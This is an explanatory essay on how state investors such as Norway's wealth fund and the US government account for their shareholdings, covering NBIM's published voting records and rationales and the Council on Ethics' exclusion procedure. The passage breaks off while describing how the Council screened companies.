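# Published voting records and ownership policies as accountability for state investors

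## Why does a government that acts as a shareholder need to account for its decisions?

Governments own shares in companies through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's surplus in financial markets, through public pension funds, or directly, as when a treasury rescues a bank. A state investor is a government body or state-owned fund that holds shares. It can influence companies as any shareholder can, by voting, talking to managers in private and selling. A ministry acting as a shareholder can mostly avoid the legal procedure it would have to follow to seek the same change through regulation.

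The main remedy governments have tried is disclosure. State investors publish how they plan to use their shares, how they voted, and why they refuse to own certain companies. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG), the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, is the leading example. Countries with little tradition of state ownership now face the problem too. The United States took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) has since written a briefing on possible government stakes in private AI firms.

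### What a share gives its holder

A share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits and a few rights over the company's direction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the basic rights in its Principles of Corporate Governance: to receive information, to vote at the general meeting, to elect and remove directors, and to transfer the shares. Shareholders should also be able to question the board and propose resolutions, though the OECD thinks it reasonable to require a minimum holding first. Large investors can often also meet privately with managers and directors, which investors call engagement, and can sell their shares if they dislike what they hear.

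Shareholders can influence the people who run a company, but they do not run it themselves. The OECD says that a corporation "cannot be managed by shareholder referendum", so the board and the executives it selects are responsible for strategy and operations.

Shareholders' formal rights can also weaken in practice. American companies that wanted to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, whether they would object. The staff stopped answering such requests altogether on 14 August 2026, with the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies must still file their reasons at least 80 days before they file their final meeting papers, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.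 But a shareholder who thinks those reasons are bad can no longer rely on SEC staff to give an informal view.

### Three kinds of state investor

The value of these rights depends on the size of the stake and on who holds it. A fund such as the GPFG owns small stakes in thousands of companies and can rarely decide a vote alone. Any influence it has must therefore come from the breadth of its holdings, from private dialogue and from the attention other investors pay to it.

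A state holding company is a government-owned firm that owns shares in other firms. After the bank rescues of 2008, for example, the British Treasury owned all of UK Financial Investments (UKFI), which owned 70% of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). The OECD notes that a dominant state shareholder can in many cases decide votes at general meetings by itself and can usually determine who sits on the board. It warns that the state may abuse this power by pursuing aims that harm the other shareholders.

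A ministry can also hold shares itself. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 American deals worth about $26.7 billion. The largest gave the Department of Commerce a claim to 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, with no board seat or information rights. The government also promised to support the company in all shareholder votes, with "limited exceptions", according to Semafor. A golden share, by contrast, represents little or no capital but lets its holder veto certain decisions. The U.S. government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

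*The Shareholder President*, a law-review article on the Intel deal, gives a reason to worry about the government's stake even though it carries little formal power. The government is both Intel's investor and its regulator, and it is run by politicians. A company may try to please a shareholder like this in the hope of gentler regulation, and the politician in charge may call off an investigation to protect the share price. The article illustrates the second danger with an invented chemicals company whose product causes cancer. This is an argument from incentives, but the incentives are real, and they exist even if the government never votes its shares.

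### A regulator and a shareholder compared

Suppose a government wants banks to lend less to polluting industries. It can write a rule for every bank or pressure the bank it owns. The regulator's column below describes a US federal agency making a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and omits that law's exceptions.

| | Regulator making a rule | Government using its shares |
|---|---|---|
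| Whom must it consult? | The public, which can comment on a published draft | Nobody, unless a statute or the investor's own mandate requires it |
| Does it owe reasons? | Yes, with the final rule | No general duty |
| Can a court review the decision? | Yes, for breach of statute and for arbitrariness | In principle, but with few legal standards to apply |
| Who can remove the decision-maker? | The president, though Congress has tried to shield the heads of some agencies | The minister or president in charge; at a fund or holding company, whoever appoints its board |

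The entry on courts relies largely on an English High Court case, *The Queen on the application of People and Planet v HM Treasury* (2009). The Treasury had told UKFI to behave as a commercial shareholder at arm's length from government. People & Planet, a campaign group, wanted UKFI to press RBS to stop lending to ventures that harmed the climate or showed too little respect for human rights, and it asked the court for permission to challenge the policy. Mr Justice Sales refused permission. He held that public-law principles bound the Treasury but left it "a very wide discretion", because it was using the Crown's ordinary powers as a shareholder and no statute set out what it had to consider.

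The judge accepted the Treasury's written reasons. Officials had argued that a more political approach would reach only two banks, unsettle investors, and conflict with the directors' legal duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. They also argued that direct regulation would serve environmental aims better. The campaigners lost on every ground. However, the judge thought it at least arguable that the Treasury had to appraise its policy properly under the Green Book, the government's guidance on policy appraisal, once it had accepted that it should use it. No law had required the Treasury to do so. This matters for disclosure because courts may hold a state owner to a procedure that it adopted voluntarily.

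When the US government took stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009, Congress effectively blocked judicial review of the programme but created other checks: an oversight board, a congressional panel that reported every thirty days, standing audits and a special inspector general. *The Shareholder President* points out that Congress created no such checks for the Intel deal because it played no part in it. A legal complaint quoted in a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, *How the Federal Government Turned Intel Into a Puppet* (2026), contends that no law authorises the purchase. *The Shareholder President* also called the Supreme Court precedent that protects the heads of independent agencies from dismissal "all but dead". If that is right, the president can direct both the government's decisions as a shareholder and the agencies that regulate the company.

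Citizens cannot withdraw from the state's portfolio, whereas a private investor who is unhappy with a fund can usually take the money elsewhere. This weakens the state's claim to the freedom of private shareholders, who owe the public no reasons, even when it invests on commercial terms. The arm's-length policy at RBS still had real merits, because it kept ministers out of individual lending decisions and protected the minority shareholders. The OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises treat the general public as the ultimate shareholders of such companies and call for the companies to be at least as accountable to the public as a listed company should be to its own shareholders. Company law protects the other shareholders from an overbearing state, but it offers nothing to a citizen who thinks the state has used its shares badly.

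### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians often use the word to mean little more than good behaviour, but Bovens's definition is narrow enough that a reader can check whether a real institution meets it.

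The forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body, or more loosely the press and interest groups. The actor first informs the forum, then the two debate, and finally the forum judges. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it an actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", which covers bad publicity and forced resignation as well as fines. The forum need not impose these itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually relies on parliament to press the minister.

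Accountability in this sense requires a particular body to scrutinise a state investor's decisions after they are made. A fund could publish every vote online and survey the whole population about its ethics without meeting this requirement. Transparency does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what the fund publishes, and consultation gathers opinions before a decision is made.

### From the citizen to the company

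Authority over a state's shares passes down a chain. Citizens elect a parliament, parliament entrusts powers to a ministry, and the ministry sets a mandate for a fund manager. The manager votes for a company's board, which oversees the company. Each body should account for its decisions to the one above it. The OECD describes a very similar "complex chain of agents" for state-owned companies and observes that the principals are remote or hard to identify.

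Suppose engineers at a mining company doubt that a dam is safe. Their managers decide how much of that doubt reaches the board. The board publishes what securities law requires and perhaps tells a large investor more in a private meeting. The fund manager, who has thousands of other companies to watch, reports only the total number of meetings held that year. The ministry condenses the manager's report into a few pages for parliament, where the financial return is likely to get most of the attention. Nobody has lied, but the dam is no longer mentioned. At the next election, each citizen casts one vote on the dam, the fund, taxes, schools and everything else.

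Roytburg found no consolidated ledger of the US government's holdings, which are spread across at least four agencies. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has the most complete public list, but its total of 29 deals and $26.5 billion differs slightly from hers. Federal budget rules record a share purchase as spending and have little means of recognising returns, so the rise in the Intel stake's value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion appears in no budget document. There are also no public securities filings to consult for the government's stakes in private companies. The bank rescues were supervised more tightly, but in 2009 their inspector general complained to Congress that taxpayers had no account of what the recipients were doing with their money.

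A long chain also involves so many people in a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The minister can point to the fund's independence, the fund to its mandate, and the company's directors to their duty towards all shareholders, and all of them may be right.

### What disclosure can supply

State investors use three main instruments to repair the chain, and each fits a different part of Bovens's definition.

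An ownership policy is a published statement of why the state owns shares, what it expects of companies and how it will use its votes. The investor writes it before acting, so it doesn't explain particular decisions, but it gives those who hold the investor to account a standard for judging those decisions. Parliament can hardly criticise a fund for ignoring executive pay if the fund never said it cared about pay.

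A voting record lists how the investor voted on each item at each meeting, but not why. An investor might vote against a director because of a safety failure or because the director sits on too many other boards, and the record would look the same. Publishing the reason for a vote, known as a voting rationale, fills part of that gap. Voting records also leave out engagement with companies, which may be where the investor did most of its persuading.

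A published, reasoned decision provides the most accountability. In it, the investor sets out the facts it found, the rule it applied and the argument that links them, for instance when it bars the fund from holding a company's securities (an exclusion). This both explains and justifies the decision, and it makes questioning much easier because a critic can dispute a fact or a step in the argument. The RBS judgment depended on a document of roughly this kind. The judge could test the Treasury's reasoning because officials had written it down.

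None of the three can create a forum, because a published document does not oblige a minister to appear before a committee, give anyone the right to ask a follow-up question, or put a manager's job at risk. Those powers have to come from a statute, a parliament's own rules or the terms on which the state appoints the people who run its investments. Where they exist, the forum can use the disclosed information. Otherwise, its effect depends on journalists and campaigners finding the embarrassing item and drawing enough attention to it.

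### Acceptance and desert

Accountability is often defended as a source of legitimacy, a word with two senses that are easily confused. A body has perceived legitimacy, or public legitimacy, when people accept its right to decide, even if they dislike its decisions. Deserved legitimacy depends on whether the body has earned that acceptance by acting within its authority, giving honest reasons and submitting to correction.

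A state investor may not have the level of public acceptance it merits. Citizens may trust a fund for its good returns while knowing nothing about how it votes, and a scrupulous fund may lose the public's confidence over one unpopular sale. A survey can measure acceptance but cannot establish whether the fund merits it. Bovens's test mainly addresses merit, because it helps to show whether anyone can call the investor to account, whatever the public thinks. Disclosure can even reduce acceptance. A fund that reveals it has backed management at nearly every meeting gives citizens a better basis for judging it, and may well lose their approval as a result.

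## How does Norway's fund publish its votes, and what can a reader learn from them?

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the unit of Norway's central bank that runs the GPFG, votes at nearly every company the fund owns. Anyone can look up a company on NBIM's website and find each proposal, the board's recommendation and NBIM's vote. NBIM posts its votes five days before the shareholder meeting "where practicable" and explains any vote against the board's recommendation.

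When the fund began buying shares in 1998, its regulations barred Norges Bank from using the fund's ownership rights, including voting, unless this was necessary to protect the fund's financial interests. The fund cast its first vote on 28 March 2003, at HSBC, according to NBIM's *Investing responsibly*, a 2020 history of its ownership work. That year it voted on 514 items at 39 meetings and abstained on 58% of them, often because it cared about only one item and did not want the cost of researching the others.

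### From a yearly list to advance notice

At first NBIM reported only totals, such as the number of meetings and the share of votes against boards. In March 2008 it first released its votes at individual companies, covering all of 2007. NBIM's *Disclosure of voting records 2007* (2008) did not comment on individual decisions and referred readers to the voting guidelines. After that, NBIM published a new list each year with its annual report, months after most of the meetings.

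Publishing votes only once a year became awkward in 2013, during a public debate about whether shareholders should hold JPMorgan Chase's board responsible for large trading losses. Other investors had started to use NBIM's votes as a reference point and needed them sooner. From the third quarter of 2013, NBIM published each vote one business day after the meeting.

In 2015, NBIM began publishing some of its votes before the shareholder meeting. Some American pension funds already did this, but usually too late to affect the debate, according to *Norway fund to declare vote intentions* (2014), a Financial Times article reprinted in Dawn. NBIM started with shareholder resolutions on climate reporting at BP and Royal Dutch Shell. It was not opposing either board, since both had recommended that shareholders support the resolutions, as NBIM's *Supporting shareholder resolutions on climate reporting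 in BP and Shell* acknowledged. Euro2day's *Norway oil fund begins policy of revealing how it votes* reported that NBIM planned to cover no more than ten companies that year.

By 2020 NBIM had announced 21 votes in advance, mainly on climate risk, mergers and board elections. It admitted that this approach was selective and skewed towards countries where shareholders file many proposals. It therefore decided to publish every vote in advance from 2021, at least a year sooner than it had previously indicated, according to Bloomberg's *World's biggest wealth fund to publish all vote plans by 2021*. NBIM still does this, and had published its votes for BP's meeting on 23 April 2026 by the Saturday before, according to The Manila Times' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund supports BP chair's election* (2026).

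NBIM's published reasons cover votes from 1 April 2020, although it announced the policy seven weeks later. NBIM's *More transparency on voting* introduced the policy "with effect from today", together with a paper on the voting process that NBIM's *Asset manager perspectives* page dates to 20 May 2020, but the explanations on NBIM's website go back to 1 April. A spokeswoman quoted in *NBIM prepares to up voting transparency* (2021) said NBIM began publishing reasons in 2019. That must be a mistake, because NBIM's *Responsible investment 2020* lists the explanations among the things it began during 2020.

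Before then, NBIM had mostly not published its reasons because it did not want to single out companies or directors. The record of an earlier Shell meeting, for example, lists NBIM's vote against a shareholder request for greenhouse-gas targets but no reason for it.

### NBIM's case for openness

NBIM says it publishes its votes to inform companies, Norwegians and other investors. It wants companies to be able to predict and understand its votes. It says that Norwegians, as the fund's beneficiaries, want to know how it uses their ownership rights, and that openness makes it accountable for its decisions. Many other investors buy voting recommendations from specialist firms called proxy advisers, and NBIM worries that this market works badly because too little information is available.

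The last of these aims is in tension with the disclaimer beneath every record, which says the disclosure "is not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders". In its report for 2025, NBIM wrote that its transparency extends its impact beyond its stake and that "others take notice" when it publishes votes. The disclaimer also says the disclosure is not a proxy solicitation, a formal request for other shareholders' votes, so its wording was probably chosen more for legal reasons than to describe NBIM's strategy. Still, NBIM plainly knows that publishing a vote early can influence other shareholders as well as account for how the fund uses its own influence.

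NBIM's policy of explaining only votes against the board also reflects a choice of audience. Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance officer, argued in 2020 that NBIM normally supports boards, so companies and the public mainly need to know why it sometimes doesn't. The policy works well for a director who has just lost NBIM's support, but less well for a Norwegian who thinks the fund is too kind to oil companies and wants to know why it voted with their boards.

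### How NBIM produces a vote

Under its public *Global voting guidelines*, NBIM supports the board by default, because shareholders elect directors to run the company. It withholds support if it thinks that the board cannot work effectively or that shareholders' rights are not protected.

Many of the guidelines are simple enough for a computer to apply. NBIM opposes directors who attended fewer than 75% of board meetings over two years and, in developed markets, those who sit on more than five boards. It rejects an auditor that earned more than half its fees from non-audit services two years in a row. Other guidelines require judgement, such as whether a board has made "material failures" in overseeing climate risk. NBIM describes the guidelines as non-binding and warns that consistency does not mean voting the same way every year or at every company.

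An online platform collects each meeting's agenda, the board's position and proxy advisers' recommendations. It also supplies an initial recommendation on each resolution, based on NBIM's guidelines, and NBIM votes that way automatically unless someone changes the recommendation. By its 2020 account, NBIM made about 87% of its decisions this way, mostly at smaller companies that made up around 30% of the value of its shares. NBIM had five people working on voting in early 2021, according to *NBIM prepares to up voting transparency*, and it had voted on 121,619 resolutions the year before. Without automation, each person would have had to consider more than 24,000.

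The staff can therefore concentrate on large companies and difficult questions. Portfolio managers, who choose the fund's investments, contributed to only 9.4% of voting decisions in 2019, but those decisions involved companies that made up about half of the equity portfolio by value. NBIM also set up a referral system in 2015 for cases that the guidelines do not settle, such as mergers.

Shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues are among the hardest cases. They made up only 0.2% of the resolutions NBIM voted on, but it called them "often the most difficult decisions we make". Its support for them had ranged from 27% to 52% over seven years, which was less predictable than it wanted. In 2019 it adopted three tests:

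- The issue must be material to the company.
- The proposal must not impose a strategy, detailed methods or unrealistic targets.
- NBIM must consider what the company is already doing.

In 2025 NBIM voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 meetings. It followed the board's recommendation on 94% of proposals, and on every item at 70% of meetings, so it departed from the board's advice on roughly 6,500 proposals and at about 3,300 meetings. Some of these votes reflected its long-standing preference for the chair and the chief executive to be different people, which led it to oppose the election of the chair at 339 American companies. It voted against directors over sustainability much less often, opposing at least one director at 35 companies it considered to have heightened sustainability risk.

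### One meeting, line by line

The agenda below, from an ordinary record, shows how much a reader can learn from a single meeting. It included the election of two new directors, Hans Ploos van Amstel and Jan Berntsson, and a request for permission to issue shares. The proposals are worded more plainly here than in NBIM's record.

| Item | Proposal | Board's recommendation | NBIM's vote | Published reason |
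|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening of the meeting | None | None | None |
| 2 | Choice of a person to chair the meeting | For | For | None |
| 3 | List of the shareholders present | None | None | None |
| 4 | Agenda | For | For | None |
| 5 | Choice of people to check the minutes | None | None | None |
| 6 | Confirmation that the company called the meeting properly | For | For | None |
| 7 | Board of eight members with no deputies | For | For | None |
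| 8.a | Hans Ploos van Amstel as a new director | For | For | None |
| 8.b | Jan Berntsson as a new director | For | For | None |
| 9 | Pay of the new directors | For | For | None |
| 10 | Issue of new shares, up to 10% of existing ones, without pre-emptive rights | For | Against | Voting rights should be proportionate to rights to the company's cash flow |
| 11 | Programme to buy back shares | For | For | None |
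| 12 | Close of the meeting | None | None | None |

Four lines are formalities on which NBIM did not vote. It voted with the board on eight of the other nine, but three of those eight votes (items 2, 4 and 6) were also about procedure. NBIM's annual figures presumably include such items, in which case the 94% agreement rate partly reflects votes that nobody would contest.

Items 8.a and 8.b matter more because they decide who joins the board. NBIM supported both candidates without giving a reason. A reader who knows the guidelines can assume that neither candidate broke one of the numerical rules, but cannot tell whether anyone at NBIM looked at their qualifications or whether the system cast the votes automatically.

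NBIM seems to have objected to Item 10 because some shares carry more votes than others. Its published reason repeats its guideline on voting rights almost word for word and refers to its position paper on multiple share classes. The loss of pre-emptive rights, which protect existing shareholders from dilution by letting them buy new shares before outsiders can, does not seem to have been the reason. NBIM's current guidelines set the limit for a general permission to issue shares without these rights at 20% of existing shares in developed markets and 30% in emerging ones, well above the 10% in this proposal. The record does not identify the shares that caused the problem or show whether NBIM would have accepted the proposal if the company had offered a different class.

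### Quoting a rule and arguing a case

A quotation from the guidelines can be enough to explain a vote. At a meeting in 2026, NBIM voted against an item called "Other Business" because it had too little information to make an informed decision. That reason is sufficient because the item's title shows that the company had not disclosed what shareholders would be approving. For the meeting in the table, however, the reader is given the rule but not the fact that made it apply.

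NBIM gave a much more specific reason for its vote before Shell's meeting on 21 May 2024. Follow This, a Dutch campaign group that files climate resolutions at oil companies, had joined 27 institutional investors in proposing a resolution on Shell's alignment with the Paris Agreement on climate change. Those investors managed €4 trillion between them, according to Follow This' *Most Norwegian investors prefer voting over selling Big Oil shares* (2024). NBIM, which owned about 3% of Shell, sided with the board and opposed the resolution. Follow This' *Largest sovereign wealth fund, Norges Bank, will vote against Paris-alignment at Shell* reproduces NBIM's explanation.

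NBIM acknowledged that Shell's strategy had changed under its new chief executive, but believed that the strategy "sufficiently retains the core components of a Paris-aligned transition plan" and of NBIM's own climate expectations, which include interim and net-zero targets. It also said it had encouraged Shell to disclose more about its direction in the mid-2030s. NBIM's general rule did not require this explanation, because it voted with the board.

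The explanation gave critics a specific claim to dispute. Mark van Baal, the founder of Follow This, immediately said he found it remarkable to call a company Paris-aligned if it would not reduce its total emissions this decade. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he was campaigning for his own resolution. But his objection was about Shell's emissions, which anyone can investigate, whereas a critic of the vote on item 10 would first have had to work out what NBIM was objecting to.

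The Shell rationale still falls short of a full reasoned decision. NBIM cited no emissions figures and did not explain what it counts as a "sufficient" transition plan. It also discussed Shell's strategy but not the resolution itself. A reader cannot tell whether NBIM thought the resolution too prescriptive or merely unnecessary, and the answer would affect what campaigners should file next year.

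### What an outsider can check

An outsider can compare NBIM's voting records with its guidelines to look for inconsistencies, which are easiest to find under the numerical rules. If NBIM supported a director of a large American company who sat on seven boards, anyone could point to the rule and ask why. The most heated disputes are about the qualitative rules, which are much harder to enforce from outside.

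Follow This' *Norwegian Voting Report* (2024) found that in 2023 NBIM opposed the group's climate resolutions at Shell, BP and TotalEnergies but supported similar ones at Chevron and Exxon. These votes may still be consistent, because NBIM's guidelines allow it to support a proposal at a company with large gaps in its reporting and oppose a similar one at a company without them. Follow This complained that NBIM's explanation made it impossible to tell where it draws the line between a reasonable request for disclosure and an attempt to impose a strategy. That complaint seems fair, because words such as "reasonable" and "overly prescriptive" leave NBIM so much discretion that a critic can hardly ever prove it broke its own rules.

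The Norwegian environmental group Framtiden i våre hender (Future in Our Hands) tried a broader test in *NBIM VoteWatch*, which examined 21 climate resolutions at 16 companies in the first half of 2024 and classified the reasons NBIM gave for its votes. NBIM opposed 17 of the resolutions, according to TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions*. Eivind Fliflet, who leads NBIM's environmental team, replied that close analysis often leads NBIM to reject proposals whose topic and language match its own expectations. The group had chosen resolutions that three advocacy organisations had flagged as critical, so its test partly measured whether NBIM agrees with campaigners. The votes are still good evidence that a company opposing a contested climate resolution can expect NBIM's support, even where NBIM shares the resolution's general aim.

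Outsiders can also follow changes over time, though they may need help to interpret them. NBIM voted against boards' recommendations in 9.5% of cases in 2007 and 13.8% in 2013, but only 5.5% in 2016. The number fell after NBIM reviewed its votes in 2015 and decided to concentrate on a few core principles. It had found that it was opposing boards on large and small issues without clear priorities, and it was uncomfortable about seeming less supportive of boards than its peers. Someone with only the records might conclude instead that companies had improved or that NBIM had become more timid.

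NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals from shareholders in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026). Fewer proposals reached the ballot (316, down from 472), but that explains only part of the decline, because NBIM's rate of support also fell, from about 34% to 23%. NBIM attributes this to the declining quality of the proposals. Because NBIM publishes its individual votes and not only totals, a reader could test that explanation, though it would mean reading several hundred proposals.

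A reader can compare NBIM's positions on climate reporting at BP over more than a decade. In 2015 NBIM announced its support for a resolution asking BP to report more on climate change. In April 2026 it backed the board's proposals to withdraw two earlier resolutions on climate reporting, which BP said were superseded by standardised reporting. The votes alone don't show whether NBIM accepted this argument or became less demanding.

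The Norwegian broadcaster NRK also used the published records to analyse votes at more than 800 technology companies. It found that NBIM had supported 89.8% of boards' proposals and opposed 54.6% of those from shareholders, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). Ihenacho answered that boards know their companies best and that some proposals are too detailed or serve particular interests. A Progress Party politician argued that politicians should stay out of individual investment decisions, while one from the Red Party replied that every such vote is political. In Bovens's terms, the press questioned NBIM and NBIM answered, but neither the broadcaster nor the campaigners could impose any consequence beyond bad publicity.

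### What stays hidden

NBIM held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025. It publishes the number of meetings on each topic (for example, 422 on climate change and 863 on capital management) and short accounts of some dialogues. A reader can learn from these what NBIM talked about, but seldom what it asked for or how the company answered.

This gap matters most when NBIM defends a vote. In May 2026 Framtiden i våre hender reported that NBIM had opposed management in only three of 23 priority votes at 12 oil and gas companies the previous year. Boursorama's *Le fonds souverain norvégien pas à la hauteur de ses ambitions climatiques* (2026) reported NBIM's response that voting is one of many tools and that it engages with large emitters directly and in depth. This may be true, and a shareholder with good access to a board can reasonably prefer a private conversation to a public vote against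 management. But the public cannot see these conversations, so it cannot judge whether they justify NBIM's votes.

Readers also learn little from the records about how NBIM weighs close cases. A vote that the system cast automatically looks the same as one that staff debated for a week. If a portfolio manager wanted to oppose a director and colleagues overruled the manager, the public would see only the word "For". Reasons can be missing even for a vote against a proposal, because NBIM's rule on giving reasons applies only where it departs from a recommendation by the board. For instance, NBIM's *Kinnevik AB* record gives no reasons for its votes against several shareholder proposals on which the Swedish company's board had made no recommendation.

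A reader also cannot tell from the records whether a vote mattered, because they contain neither the result of the meeting nor the number of shares NBIM voted. That number can differ greatly from its published holding, because NBIM lends shares to other investors for a fee and cannot vote those it has lent. It always keeps some shares in each company so that it can vote, and it can restrict lending before an important meeting. NBIM itself may not know whether its votes were counted. In 2020 it wrote that in most markets it received no confirmation that the company had received them.

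Voting results, where companies publish them, help only a little in judging NBIM's influence. Both boards supported the BP and Shell resolutions of 2015, and shareholders approved them by large majorities, so they would almost certainly have passed without NBIM. Its early announcement might have persuaded other shareholders, but a list of NBIM's votes cannot show that. NBIM is now working with researchers at École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and HEC Lausanne to find out whether announcing its votes in advance changes the outcome.

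## How did Norway's Council on Ethics reach and publish its exclusion decisions?

The GPFG's voting records cover only companies it still owns. Norway also had a public procedure for deciding which companies the fund should not own, which ran from December 2004 until the government suspended it in November 2025. The Council on Ethics, a small independent body, investigated companies and recommended excluding some of them. The Ministry of Finance decided whether to follow the Council's recommendations until 2015, when Norges Bank took over. The public could read both the decision and the recommendation behind it, and the recommendation gave far fuller reasons than NBIM gives for its votes.

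### Why owning a share might be wrong

At first Norway screened the fund only for breaches of international law. The Abolition Forum's *The implications of the ethical guidelines for the Norwegian Petroleum Fund* explains that very few treaties forbid purely financial investments. Politicians and campaigners therefore began to ask for ethical rules too. In autumn 2002 the government appointed a committee under Hans Petter Graver, a professor in Oslo. The committee reported in June 2003, and parliament endorsed guidelines in line with its proposal, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007).

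The committee had to decide whose ethics the fund should follow. Norwegians hold different moral views, and many of the people the fund is meant to benefit have not been born. In its report, published in English as the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, the committee looked for an "overlapping consensus", meaning norms that people accept for different reasons. For example, a Christian and a utilitarian can both condemn theft, the Christian out of religious duty and the utilitarian because theft makes people unhappy.

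The committee drew such norms from international documents on human rights, labour and the environment, such as the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for companies. It did not think it could derive them from Norwegian foreign policy, which mixes altruism with national interest. Relying on international documents kept the rules narrow. The committee wanted to bar producers of nuclear weapons and cluster bombs, but found too little agreement to bar arms manufacturers in general, and its members disagreed about tobacco. The original guidelines, issued by the Norwegian government (2004), left tobacco out, but later versions included it.

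The committee also had to explain why owning a small stake in a bad company would be wrong. It justified exclusion as a way for the fund to avoid complicity in future wrongs. It did not want the fund to punish companies. It also did not recommend exclusion as a way to influence them, because it thought it unrealistic that one fund's sale could cut off a company's capital.

The report uses a bank robbery to illustrate complicity. Someone who holds the door open for the robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have opened it himself. The robber's children are not accomplices, even though the crime pays for their upbringing. The committee considered an investor closer to the person at the door. Unlike the children, who did not choose their father, an investor is free to invest elsewhere. An investor also buys shares to profit from the company and forms a lasting connection with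 it.

This argument is weaker for people who judge actions only by their consequences. If the fund sells its shares, another investor buys them and the company carries on as before. The committee admitted that, on this view, a financial investor is unlikely to be an accomplice. Norwegians who agree that forced labour is wrong can still disagree about whether owning 1% of a company implicates them in it, so the consensus may cover less than the committee hoped.

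The committee limited complicity to wrongs that the investor could have anticipated and that the company had some real power over. A second committee, chaired by Mestad, clarified in 2020 that a company could "contribute" to a wrong without being legally complicit in it, for example by causing, facilitating or encouraging a business partner's violation.

### Products and conduct

Under the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022), the last version before the suspension, the fund "shall not" own companies that make certain weapons, tobacco or recreational cannabis. This rule applied to a tobacco company even if it treated its workers well.

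For conduct, the guidelines stated that the bank "may" exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that it contributed to serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption or one of several other wrongs. This wording gave the Council and the bank much more discretion. It was also more realistic, because nobody could check the behaviour of every company in a portfolio of more than 7,000.

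The product rules also required judgement. The Graver committee thought it pointless to exclude a company for making screws that end up in a bomb, because almost everyone would then be complicit. But nuclear weapons contain hundreds of specially made components, and in 2017 the Council hired an expert to help decide which ones mattered. The Council had not regarded submarines that can carry nuclear weapons as sufficient grounds for exclusion. Politicians settled the question in 2021 by extending the rule to delivery systems.

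The numbers below come from the company lists in the Norwegian government's *Observation and exclusion of companies* and are as of the end of 2025. A company under observation stays in the fund while the Council monitors its conduct.

| Ground | Excluded | Under observation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 14 | 0 |
| Cluster munitions | 2 | 0 |
| Tobacco | 19 | 0 |
| Cannabis | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental damage | 27 | 1 |
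| Environmental damage and human rights together | 4 | 1 |
| Human rights | 10 | 1 |
| Individuals' rights in war or conflict | 21 | 2 |
| Weapons sales to certain states | 3 | 0 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 4 | 0 |
| Corruption and other financial crime | 4 | 3 |
| Other serious violations | 3 | 1 |
| **Total on the Council's advice** | **115** | **9** |
| Coal (decided by the bank alone) | 65 | 11 |

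From 2016 Norges Bank could exclude coal miners and power producers without a recommendation from the Council, which played no part in any of the 65 coal exclusions. The bank could exclude a company that got at least 30% of its income from thermal coal, or based at least 30% of its operations on it. From 2019 it could also exclude more diversified companies with very large coal businesses. The size thresholds today are 20 million tonnes mined a year or 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity.

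The bank also had to consider a coal company's plans. In May 2025 the bank ended its exclusion of the German energy company RWE, praising its shift towards renewable energy. RWE was under observation at the end of the year. The bank had to explain the decisions it took on its own initiative, but the public had no separate Council recommendation to compare them with.

### Risk rather than guilt

In conduct cases, the Council asked whether there was an "unacceptable risk" of a serious violation now or in the future, and it considered a company's past mainly as evidence of what the company would do next.

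Two cases from 2025 show how this test differs from a finding of guilt. American authorities had fined Toronto-Dominion Bank $3 billion in 2024 for failures in its money-laundering controls, and its US subsidiary had pleaded guilty to offences. The Council recommended only observation because it thought the fines gave the bank a reason to improve, and because the bank had already replaced many staff and announced new investment. The Council cited no court conviction against the machinery maker Caterpillar, but recommended excluding it because it was about to deliver more bulldozers.

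The Graver committee did not require the Council to prove a company guilty, and for very serious wrongs it was willing to exclude a company as a precaution. It reasoned that no company has a right to the fund's money. An exclusion was therefore not a formal decision under Norway's Public Administration Act, and it was not necessarily an accusation against the company.

That describes the legal position fairly, but it will probably reassure few companies. An official document that links a company to war crimes or corruption can damage its reputation whether or not it is called an accusation. The low standard of proof made it even more important that the company could answer before the Council made its recommendation.

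### From a news report to a recommendation

In 2025 the Council's five members were a former chief executive of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, a lawyer at the oil company Equinor, a plant ecologist, an economist who had been deputy governor of Norges Bank, and a specialist in humanitarian law. The guidelines guaranteed the Council's independence, but the ministry set its budget and appointed its members from Norges Bank's nominations.

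Nine staff did most of the work, with a budget of NOK 20.3 million, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*. The budget was less than a thousandth of the value of the fund's Caterpillar shares.

A case usually began with screening. The Council hired one service to look for companies with prohibited products and another to look for news of misconduct. It also followed specialist databases, took tips from organisations and individuals, and surveyed high-risk industries itself. It assessed every company flagged for its products, but prioritised conduct cases by how serious and widespread the violation was, how closely the company was involved and how likely the violation was to continue.

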